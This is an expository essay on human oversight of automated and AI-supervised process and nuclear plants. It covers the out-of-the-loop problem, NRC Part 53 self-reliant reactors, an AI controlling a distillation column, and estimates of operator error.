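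In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists. They varied how much control the person kept, and then the expert system failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with lower situation awareness, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. If so, better screens alone would not solve the problem, because an operator can see every reading without thinking about what it implies.

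Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested ten levels of automation on thirty university students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate as many as possible before they reached it. There were always too many, so the students needed a strategy. In some trials the automation failed three times at random, for a minute each time. The students eliminated the most boxes when the computer carried out actions they had chosen, and fewer when it also helped to devise the strategy. But having the computer carry out the actions, which helped most in normal running, made the students recover less well when the automation failed.

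This trade-off is often called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), base it on their meta-analysis of 2014, which combined 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did and by how well people performed, then compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, its formula is:

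τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A pair is in the same order if the condition with more automation also has the higher score. Tau is +1 if this holds for every pair, −1 if it holds for none, and near 0 if there is no pattern. The averages were:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
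| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it also tended to reduce awareness and make failures harder to handle. The numbers measure how consistent these tendencies were, not how large. An average of −0.34 could come from differences of seconds or minutes, and some experiments found no harm.

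The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although only two of the six appear to have contributed to the second figure. If the finding holds, it matters even for an AI that only gives advice. An AI that reports a blocked vent is still on the safer side of this change, but one that also recommends cutting the feed is selecting an action, even though the operator still makes the decision. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke make a similar argument about AI decision aids in general in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They think such aids often replace a person's analysis without anyone intending it, which risks turning the decision-maker into a passive supervisor.

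### Whether the effect reaches real control rooms

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and many of the tasks were simple. Nuclear operators train for years and work in crews, so they might not show the same lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant, where a computerised system helped them carry out procedures. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work.

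Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the computerised aid kept working. The study had only eight crews, a small number for showing that an effect is absent. It measured awareness by asking which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also met a similar valve fault in all four scenarios, so it can't have surprised them for long.

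The objection about the valve is correct, but it limits where the lumberjack effect applies. In many plant upsets the process goes wrong while the automation keeps working, as with the blocked vent. An operator with a good AI might handle such an upset better than one without. The out-of-the-loop problem should be most harmful when the AI itself is wrong or stops working, and the nuclear study doesn't show how crews would cope then.

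The two sides also disagree about how far to trust the operators' own reports. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher levels of automation, and Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight. But people judge their own awareness poorly. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University experiment in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. If drivers can feel alert when they aren't, nuclear operators might also feel out of the loop when they are coping well.

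Other recent results are mixed. Tao (2021) automated the emergency procedures of a nuclear plant and found good performance and lower workload, but reduced situation awareness, the opposite of what Jamieson and Skraaning found. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task in which a simple aid highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one did more of the work. The simple aid could help people when the advanced one failed, but they did worse if the simple aid failed too, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. Overall, the evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem is good for people new to a task but inconclusive for experienced crews in a control room.

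### Rules that require a human

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing these policies expect of them. He also argues that by promising human oversight, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing what is wrong with them.

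In a plant, an ineffective approval step could displace a safeguard that might have worked. Suppose a company wants to install an AI supervisor and the regulator is uneasy. The company adds a step in which the operator approves each action, and the regulator agrees. Nobody tests whether operators can recognise a bad proposal. Without the approval step, the regulator might have demanded better evidence about the AI itself.

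Risk calculations can contain this mistake too. The earlier example, in which an upset once in ten years led to harm once in a million years, assumed that the operator would miss one upset in ten. If the operator misses nine in ten, because the AI has usually dealt with everything, the true risk is nine times the calculated risk.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency went ahead. A safety regulator could ask for the same, such as by requiring simulator trials with deliberately introduced AI errors.

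His evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, and it may not transfer fully to machinery. A judge who follows a mistaken risk score may never learn it was wrong, whereas an operator who approves a bad action may see the pressure rise within minutes. That feedback gives operators a better chance to learn when an AI is unreliable, provided the gauges are accurate and the AI makes mistakes often enough to learn from.

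### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Other readings led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident named the operators'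 actions as the main reason a minor incident became serious. It also found that poor training, unclear procedures and the control room's design had contributed to those actions. Elish argues that public discussion nevertheless focused on operator error.

Such blame is unfair to the operator and can make another accident more likely. A company that can blame an operator for failing to intervene has less reason to redesign the alarm or the AI. It may instead retrain the operator, or dismiss them and put someone else in the same position. Approval prompts make it easier to blame the operator because they leave a record of who approved what.

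Elish's cases show that operators can be blamed for accidents they had little control over, but not how often this happens. Some operators who are blamed did have the information and time to act, and the idea of a crumple zone sets no threshold for how much control a person needs before blame is fair. An inquiry could use two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power and epistemic access, to distinguish a negligent operator from one who never had a real chance to prevent the accident.

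### Design remedies

Bainbridge treats the ironies of automation as a problem that better design could reduce, and about half of her paper is about remedies. She suggests that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wants training to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

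Her remedies depend on how quickly things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only automatic equipment can respond. If reliable equipment is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, well-rehearsed manual responses can give the operator time to think. She therefore leaves the operator a smaller job than defenders of human oversight usually have in mind, but one a person could do.

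She also proposes that the automation should fail obviously and monitor for unusual movements that its own corrections might hide. The detection method of Vyas and Mercangöz already does part of this. If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For an AI supervisor, that could mean making one change at a time and stating how the pressure should change next, so that the operator can check whether it does.

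Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, also attributes the problem to design. Using aviation examples, he argues that cockpits often fail to convey what the automation is doing, which leaves crews with an incomplete understanding. Slides on the lumberjack effect hosted by NASA also end with the claim that more transparent automation reduces the harm. Kaber and Endsley favor sharing tasks between operator and computer at intermediate levels of automation. But the 2014 meta-analysis found no level below which automation brings benefits without costs, so sharing tasks probably reduces the problem without removing it.

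These replies show that companies can prevent oversight from becoming nominal, but not that they will. Most of the remedies cost money or reduce efficiency every day, to prepare for events that may not occur for years. Bainbridge thought solving the problem might take more ingenuity than ordinary automation does.

### Safer plants with less capable operators

Automation may also make a plant safer while making its operators worse at handling upsets. Suppose operators face ten upsets a year and mishandle one in twenty, or one every two years. The plant then installs automation that handles nine of the ten. The operators get out of practice and mishandle one in five of the rest, or one every five years. They are now four times as likely to mishandle each upset they face, but mishandled upsets are less than half as frequent.

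These numbers are invented, and they don't account for how severe the upsets are or for the upsets that automation itself can cause. The upsets that automation can't handle are likely to be more dangerous than the ones it can, so the harm may fall by less than the number of upsets does. If the remaining upsets did two and a half times as much harm on average, the plant would gain nothing.

Aviation's record suggests that the safety benefits of automation can outweigh the harm to operators' skills. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Cockpits became far more automated over the same period, but engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and pilot training also improved, so automation doesn't account for all of the improvement.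 Still, any damage it did to pilots' skills did not stop flying from becoming much safer.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants less automation, but it does not defend human oversight, because the plant in the example is safer even though its operators contribute less. Someone who accepts the reply could reasonably ask whether the plant should rely on operators at all.

### What the argument predicts

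If oversight does become nominal, we would expect operators who have only monitored a unit to take over less well than those who once ran it by hand. We would also expect crews to recover less well from an AI failure when the AI had been choosing actions than when it had only supplied information. And we would expect them to miss most AI errors that come without a warning, even when an independent gauge shows the correct reading, and to approve wrong proposals almost as readily as right ones.

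Training could help show why operators perform worse when they mostly watch the plant instead of controlling it. If lost skill is the main cause, regular practice should restore most of their performance. If the cause is that they don't know the plant's current state well enough, even well-trained operators should do worse after hours of watching than after hours of controlling, especially in the first few minutes of an upset.

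If Green is right, companies and regulators will count the operator as a safeguard without measuring how often operators catch the AI's mistakes. If Elish is right, operators will take the blame after accidents for failures they had neither the time nor the information to prevent. The strongest evidence against the whole case would be a trial in which ordinary crews, well into a quiet night shift, caught most of the errors testers had planted in an AI's proposals and corrected them in time.

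## The case for plants that stay safe without an operator

If operators who mostly watch are likely to struggle when something unfamiliar happens, one response is to stop depending on them. On this view, an operator may still be useful, but the safety of people living nearby should not depend on that operator being awake, skilled and right. The idea is older than AI, and from the 1970s the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that engineers should remove hazards where they can, instead of adding equipment and procedures to control them.

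This view has two versions, which need different evidence. The first relies on passive or automatic protection, such as a relief valve or a trip, which responds to a simple physical condition without any diagnosis and so can save a plant from an event that nobody understands. The second relies on an AI to take over the operator's supervisory work, including deciding what is wrong and what to do about it, so it can save the plant only if the AI chooses well.

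### The safe-state argument

If a plant has a state that is safe whatever caused the trouble, and equipment can always bring the plant to that state, nobody has to understand a novel event to survive it. People can wait to diagnose the event until the plant has stopped and is not approaching any limit.

A plant can stay safe without an operator if it meets four conditions. A simple measurement has to show that the plant is leaving its safe range. One fixed action has to work whatever the cause. The plant then has to stay in the resulting state without further action. And whatever creates the danger must not also disable the protection.

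The simulated acetone reactor comes close to meeting all four, because its reaction absorbs heat, about 55 kilojoules for each mole of hydrogen. When the heating stops, the reaction can draw only on the heat left in the tank, so it cools the liquid. Suppose the tank holds 5 tonnes of liquid and makes 10 moles of hydrogen a second. The reaction then absorbs 550 kilowatts, enough to cool the liquid by about 2°C a minute once the heating is off. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's rate halves with every 10°C of cooling, so gas production would halve in six or seven minutes and keep falling. An outlet that can carry the gas when the heating stops can therefore carry it from then on.

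The safety system cuts off the heat when the pressure rises, whether the cause is a blocked vent, a drifting sensor in the control loop, or a bad set value chosen by an AI. It does the same for a fault that nobody has imagined, provided the fault raises the pressure. But it doesn't protect against every fault. A fire under the tank would replace the heat that was cut off, and a hydrogen leak into the building might not raise the pressure at all.

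An operator or an AI that believed the false reading of 2.8 bar might also undo the protection by turning the heating back on. The plant therefore needs an interlock (automatic logic that blocks unsafe commands) to keep the heating off while the independent sensor shows a dangerous pressure.

### When stopping is not enough

Tripping a nuclear reactor is not enough, because radioactive decay goes on heating the fuel. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a simple approximation for this heat in 1948:

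P / P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, P is the remaining heat, T is how long the reactor had been running and t is the time since it stopped, both in seconds. For a large reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Remaining heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
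| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW |

After a day, the fuel could still boil away about 21 tonnes of water an hour. Something has to replace that water or remove the heat, as the staff at Fukushima Daini had to do for days. Some chemical plants have a similar problem. If a reaction gives off heat and the tank already holds all the ingredients, closing the feed valve will not stop the reaction.

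One solution is to make the cooling passive, so that it continues without pumps or people. This is much easier in a small reactor. An hour after shutdown, a reactor of 10 megawatts gives off about 100 kilowatts. A metal surface at 400°C radiates roughly 9 kilowatts per square metre to cool surroundings, so about 11 square metres, the outside of a modest tank, would be enough. The large reactor would need about 3,400 square metres, more than ten times the surface of its vessel. Even the small reactor is safe only if the heat can leave the space around it, perhaps through an air duct that has to stay open.

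The alternative is to automate the continuing work, with the system choosing among pumps, water sources and valves as an operator does now. The plant's survival would still depend on correct decisions, although a person would no longer make them.

### Self-reliant plants under US rules

American law now has a category for nuclear plants that do not depend on an operator in an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created it in *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a rule commonly called Part 53 that took effect on 29 April 2026. Companies can still apply under the older rules. The law firm Orrick's summary, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), explains that those rules were developed around large water-cooled reactors and fit many newer designs badly.

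Part 53 divides plants into two classes. An interaction-dependent-mitigation facility may rely on its operators to limit the harm from an event. A self-reliant-mitigation facility may not. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) is the government's online copy of its rules, and eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five criteria. They refer to "credited" human actions, which are those the safety analysis counts on:

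1. The plant meets its safety limits without credited human action to mitigate events.
2. The risk assessment shows acceptable results for the analysed events without human action.
3. No function required for safety relies on credited human action.
4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that would not credibly need manual operation if equipment failed.
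5. Adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, does not require any important human action.

The fourth criterion deals with the operator who turns the heating back on. A plant would not qualify if it recovers well when left alone but a confused operator could easily push it back into danger.

The Commission's replies to public comments show that it interprets these criteria strictly. One commenter proposed that a plant should qualify if it could go without human help for a fixed period, such as seven days or 72 hours. NRC (2026) rejected the proposal because an arbitrary time limit would not show that the plant reaches a defined end state without credited human action. This is the legal version of the safe-state argument. A plant that needs someone to refill a tank on the fourth day, before it has reached that state, could meet a 72-hour limit and still depend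 on human help.

Another commenter asked the NRC to list "digital software/controls" among the ways to meet the fourth criterion. The NRC declined, saying the criterion was meant to secure highly robust mechanisms against human error, such as inherent design features. Elsewhere in the same replies, however, it lets applicants choose whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. Part 53 therefore does not exclude an AI from a self-reliant plant's defences, but the applicant would have to show that the AI's protection is as hard to defeat as the rule requires. High autonomy is not enough by itself, because the test is whether safety relies on the operator.

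### The duties that remain

Self-reliant plants still have operators, called generally licensed reactor operators because the regulation itself grants the licence. According to eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the licence covers anyone whose job may involve handling the plant's controls, as long as they observe the regulation's restrictions. These operators don't apply to the Commission individually, but they must complete the plant's training and pass its examination. The Commission sets no separate medical standard for them, on the grounds that they have no role in fulfilling safety functions. It estimated that a plant would save about $2 million by using them instead of individually licensed operators.

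CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, a copy of the relevant section, lists what they must be qualified to do:

- carry out administrative tasks, including compliance with the plant's technical specifications, and judge whether equipment is fit for service
- control maintenance and changes to the plant's configuration
- comply with limits on radioactive releases
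- understand plant data and evaluate emergency conditions
- shut down the reactor from the necessary locations
- dispatch and direct operations and maintenance staff
- carry out their part of the emergency plan
- notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities

eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* sets further duties. Only licensed operators may handle the controls that directly affect the nuclear reaction or its power. An operator must monitor the plant when someone uses other equipment that may affect the reaction or its power, except while the plant is automatically matching its output to demand. An operator must also directly supervise changes to the reactor core, and do nothing else at the time, except when a plant designed to refuel while running is doing so.

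In an emergency, staff may depart from a licence condition if public safety immediately requires it and they can see no adequate permitted action, but an operator must approve the departure first. At a self-reliant plant, this can be a generally licensed operator. The plant is designed to stay safe without this person's help, but the rule gives them the final say in the kind of event that the design may not have covered.

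Even for plants designed to stay safe without an operator, the regulator wants operators to have expert advice when something unforeseen happens. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires engineering expertise to be available to the shift in all plant conditions, for situations that its procedures or training don't cover. The expert needs a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence, and must be familiar with the plant. The Commission justified the degree partly by the need for someone who can assess the causes of a "novel incident". It also allows the engineer to work off site, in which case the response time is how long they take to answer a request for help.

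### Fewer operators, further away

Part 53 does not set a number of operators. NRC guidance lets the company propose minimum staffing and qualifications, which the Commission approves or rejects. A self-reliant plant must have enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and to ensure that somebody is always responsible for them. One commenter wanted every shift to have a single manager with authority over all operations, but the Commission thought this too restrictive.

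Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, which welcomes the new rule, argues that operator requirements written for large plants can become a main source of cost and complexity for smaller or more autonomous ones. This is a good reason to match staffing to the design, but it also gives companies a reason to want their plants classed as self-reliant, so the regulator has to examine their claims closely.

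Operators may also work off site. NRC research distinguishes remote operation, in which people send commands to the reactor from outside the site boundary, from remote monitoring, in which they only collect and watch its data. Part 53 permits some operation and maintenance from a distance, as long as systems important to safety stay within their design limits. The Commission confirmed in its replies that one person may hold a licence for comparable plants at different locations if the same company runs them. Operators must be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they work. The Commission extended this requirement to both classes of plant after a commenter pointed out that operators of interaction-dependent plants might also be off site.

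The HFES, a professional society for human factors specialists, describes the goal of running many reactors across a region from one control centre. One crew could cover many plants if upsets were independent, but a storm or grid failure could disturb ten at once. The crew could attend to only one or two of them and might also lose its communications. Remote operation is therefore much easier to justify when each plant can reach a safe state by itself.

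### AI in control of a distillation column

The other version of the case, in which AI does the operator's work, has some support from working plants. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has let an AI control part of a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Engineers had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional controls.

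Yokogawa and a Japanese university built the AI using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that the AI first learned on a simulator built from plant data, so its early mistakes harmed nothing. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. The engineers then closed the loop, letting the AI move the valves itself.

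In a 35-day trial in early 2022, the AI ran without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after nearly a year of further testing, in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura reported no problems with the model. These accounts come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The accounts differ slightly on how well the AI copes with change. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that started after the shutdown in spring 2022.

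The AI controls only two valves and works within 5% of the target level, and fixed rules limit its actions. The plant's alarms, interlocks and safety instrumentation remain active, and operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional control. Sakura said the key principle was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The same is true of the AI agents at the Fadhili gas plant, while Honeywell's platform at Ruwais has the more ambitious task of handling upsets.

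During the 35-day trial, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They were able to switch it off but evidently weren't sure they should. Staff say that operators are now comfortable leaving it in control. The AI may have earned their trust, or their comfort may be an early sign of nominal oversight, and four years without trouble would be consistent with either. If operators did switch the AI off, they would also have to control valves they have had little reason to adjust since 2022.

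Yokkaichi is good evidence that AI can do a tedious control task better than people over several years, but weak evidence about novel events, because the AI works on a familiar problem and other equipment protects the column if it fails. This makes an AI supervisor harder to justify on safety grounds. If a plant can easily reach a safe state, it doesn't need the AI to prevent an accident, although the AI may prevent a costly shutdown. The AI would be essential at a plant where somebody has to keep acting for days, but safety would then depend on its judgement. Simulated plants offer a way to test that judgement before anyone depends on it.

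### Hazards nobody specified

Critics object that automatic protection covers only the hazards its designers had in mind. Part 53 gives this objection some support. Companies have to show that a plant is self-reliant during "licensing-basis events", which eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) defines as the event sequences considered in the plant's design and licensing. Safety equipment has to withstand external hazards, such as earthquakes or floods, up to a chosen severity. One commenter asked how anyone could judge whether the defences were sufficient when risk assessments are limited and their scenarios incomplete. The Commission answered that it would decide for each application, but that does not make the scenarios complete.

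Defenders can reply that protection often covers causes of failure its designers didn't list, because it responds to the plant's condition. A hot vessel radiates heat whether the pumps stopped because of a flood, a software fault or sabotage. Designers therefore need to foresee every way of blocking the path by which the heat escapes, a much shorter list than every way of losing the pumps. They could still miss something, such as a landslide that buries the air duct or a flood that fills it. Partly for this reason, defence in depth forbids relying on any single layer, however robust.

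A safe state therefore reduces how much people have to foresee, but does not eliminate the need for foresight. A human operator cannot fully make up for what people fail to foresee, as the loss of power and instruments at Fukushima Daiichi showed.

### The risks of shutting down

Bringing a plant to a safe state carries its own risks. Stopping and restarting strain the equipment and require people to carry out tasks they seldom perform, so a trip that is too sensitive can make a plant more dangerous. If a plant trips needlessly four times a year, and each shutdown and restart has one chance in 20,000 of causing a serious accident, the needless trips would cause one serious accident every 5,000 years on average. With these invented numbers, the risk is two hundred times the one in a million per year in the earlier example of layered defences.

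Engineers can reduce needless trips by installing three sensors and tripping only when two agree. They can also use safe parking instead of a full shutdown. An AI supervisor might help most by correcting small disturbances before they cause a trip. The main benefit would be fewer shutdowns, and its failures would mostly reduce production rather than endanger lives, as long as the protection system stayed independent of the AI.

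### People outside the control room

Removing the need for an operator does not remove the need for people. Someone designs the relief valve, installs it, and checks that it still opens. Because the valve sits idle for years, a fault in it stays hidden until a test or an emergency. Engineers estimate the average chance that such a device will fail when needed as:

probability of failure ≈ λ × τ / 2

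where λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ is the time between tests. A valve that develops such a fault once in fifty years has about a 1% chance of failing on demand if technicians test it every year, and about 5% if they test it every five years. The hardware is the same, so a budget cut in the maintenance department can make the plant's last defence five times less reliable without changing anything an operator would see.

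The reply is that maintenance suits people better than emergency response does. Technicians can plan the work, follow a procedure, have a colleague check it, and repeat a test that gives an odd result. The operator of the acetone reactor has about twenty minutes to act and cannot repeat anything. It seems an improvement to move human work from the emergency to the years beforehand, though the plant then depends on the company's willingness to keep paying for tests that almost always pass.

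Practical experience with the new reactors is still limited. The Swedish nuclear regulator, SSM, notes in *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) that people often cite passive safety and automation as reasons small reactors will need fewer operators, but that no reliable operating data yet support this. Although the physics of heat loss is well understood, it is still unclear how often real crews will need to act.

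### Plants that need an operator only occasionally

A plant can also fall between the two classes, running by itself almost always but relying on a person to step in when something unanticipated happens. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), who work on human factors research at the NRC, warn that this creates very different problems from a design in which the operator can do little more than shut the reactor down. In that design, the operator has to know when to shut it down. An operator who may have to intervene must understand what the automation is doing, anticipate where it will reach its limits and supervise it effectively, after long periods with little to do.

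This fits the evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem, and it means adding automation gradually can make the operator's job harder before making the operator unnecessary.

Part 53 avoids some of this by requiring a self-reliant plant to reach its end state even if the operator does nothing or makes a credible mistake. A slow or confused operator should do no serious harm in the events the designers analysed. In other events, the operator may still have to evaluate an emergency and approve a departure from the licence, with less practice than operators have today. Morrow and Hughes Green conclude that the human role is changing rather than disappearing, and they call for regular training and realistic simulation to prepare operators for rare events with serious consequences.

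## How well operators handle unfamiliar events

Even at a plant designed to stay safe by itself, American rules leave an operator to judge events that the designers did not analyse. Plants rely on people in such events because people are supposed to handle them well. For decades, safety engineers whose risk calculations count on an operator have had to estimate a human error probability, which is the chance that a person fails at a given task on one attempt. The earlier example of layered defences assumed a probability of one in ten. For a truly unfamiliar task, engineers' methods give a probability several times higher.

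### Putting a number on error

One of the best-known methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British specialist Jerry Williams first proposed in 1985. The analyst starts by choosing the type of task that best fits the job, and each type has a base probability of error. The analyst then picks whichever of 38 adverse conditions apply. Each condition has a multiplier, the most it could raise the chance of error, and the analyst judges what proportion of that maximum is present. The formula is:

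P = P₀ × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

Here P₀ is the base probability, each m is a multiplier and each a is a proportion between 0 and 1. If a is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect. If a is 1, the full multiplier applies.

Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the full tables. Suppose the operator of the acetone reactor has to bring it back to a steady state by following a procedure, with some checking. The base probability for this type of task is 0.003. The operator has rarely seen such an upset, and unfamiliarity has a multiplier of 17. Time is short, which has a multiplier of 11. If the analyst sets the proportions at 0.5 and 0.4, the calculation is:

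- unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9
- shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- P = 0.003 × 9 × 5 = 0.135

The operator would fail about one time in seven, 45 times as often as in good conditions. But the proportions depend on the analyst's judgment. An analyst who halved both would get a failure probability of 0.045, and one who thought both conditions were fully present would get 0.56.

HEART also has a type for a totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences. Its base probability is 0.55 (range 0.35 to 0.97). This almost matches the 0.56 for a procedural task with both conditions at full strength, so the tables are at least consistent with each other. In the layered defences, replacing the one-in-ten probability with 0.55 would raise the estimated frequency of harm from 1 to 5.5 in a million per year.

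At the other extreme, the table gives 0.00002 for responding correctly to system commands when an automated supervisory system accurately interprets the state of the plant. That is 27,500 times lower than the figure for the unfamiliar task. The table has no entry for cases where the system's interpretation is wrong.

### The evidence behind the numbers

Bell and Williams (2016) checked Williams's earlier multipliers in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They searched some 25,000 papers for experiments that counted errors, had at least ten participants in each experimental condition and used people representative of the workforce. Only 180 papers qualified. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, but a multiplier could pass either because new evidence supported it or because no published evidence challenged it. Where the data were scattered, they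 used their judgement to estimate a worst case. They acknowledge substantial gaps, but think the ranking of the conditions is sound and the doubt is mostly about the size of each effect.

Some of the changes matter for control rooms. The multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings rose from 1.2 to 3, and the one for severe emotional stress rose from 1.3 to 2. The review also added a multiplier of up to 4 for distraction and one of 2.4 for time of day, with people least reliable at about three in the morning.

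A better test is to compare estimates with measured error rates. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of medication errors, summarises such a test, which Barry Kirwan and colleagues ran on HEART and two other methods. The estimates correlated with the known values, and on average 72% of them were precise, meaning within a factor of ten. An estimate of 0.135 would therefore count as precise whether the true figure were 0.02, which most plants would accept, or 0.9, which no plant would accept.

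These methods also date from a time when control rooms had dials and switches. ONR's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, cites earlier work showing that they can perform poorly for tasks done through a computer. It adds that methods for predicting errors of thinking, as opposed to errors of action, are not yet fully developed. Unfamiliar events mostly produce errors of thinking. HEART is useful for identifying which conditions to improve first, but it can't establish whether operators handle unforeseen events well.

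### Licensed crews in a simulator

Simulators provide more direct evidence. For the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), fourteen licensed crews from one nuclear plant dealt with four emergencies on a full-scope simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts separately predicted how the crews would do, using various human reliability analysis (HRA) methods, including HEART. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

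Each emergency came in two versions, a basic one and a harder one with extra faults. In the first pair, a tube breaks inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The crew must find the leaking generator and isolate it. Radioactivity in the steam normally reveals the leak, but in the harder version a steam line breaks at the same moment and the radiation readings fail.

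The harder version also contains a test that closely resembles the accident at Three Mile Island. The crew uses a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then tries to close it, but the valve stays partly open. The crew has five minutes to order a backup valve shut. The indicator correctly showed the relief valve open for half the crews and wrongly showed it closed for the other half.

In the second pair, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew can't restore it, they have to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", pumping water in and letting it out through the relief valves. The procedure calls for this when the level in two of the three steam generators drops below 12%. In the harder version, two of the three gauges stick just above 12% while the generators boil dry, so a crew that waits for the gauges to meet the written condition will never start bleed and feed.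 Because of a weak pump, the crew may also spend time on a method of restoring the water supply that cannot work.

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) gives the failure counts. Simulator problems left ten usable crews in the second pair.

| Task | Complication | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | None | 1 of 14 |
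| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | Steam line break, no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Shut the backup valve within five minutes | Relief valve shown open | 0 of 7 |
| Shut the backup valve within five minutes | Relief valve shown closed | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators are dry | None | 0 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators are dry | Two of three level gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |

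(The NRC's summary says that every crew isolated the leak in the plain version, so the one failure there may be a borderline case.)

The valve test is the best controlled of these comparisons, because the leak was the same and only the indicator differed. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in the same group would have been 1 in 1,716. However, five minutes is a short time to find a fault when the panel indicates there is none, and a crew that needed six minutes would have counted as a failure.

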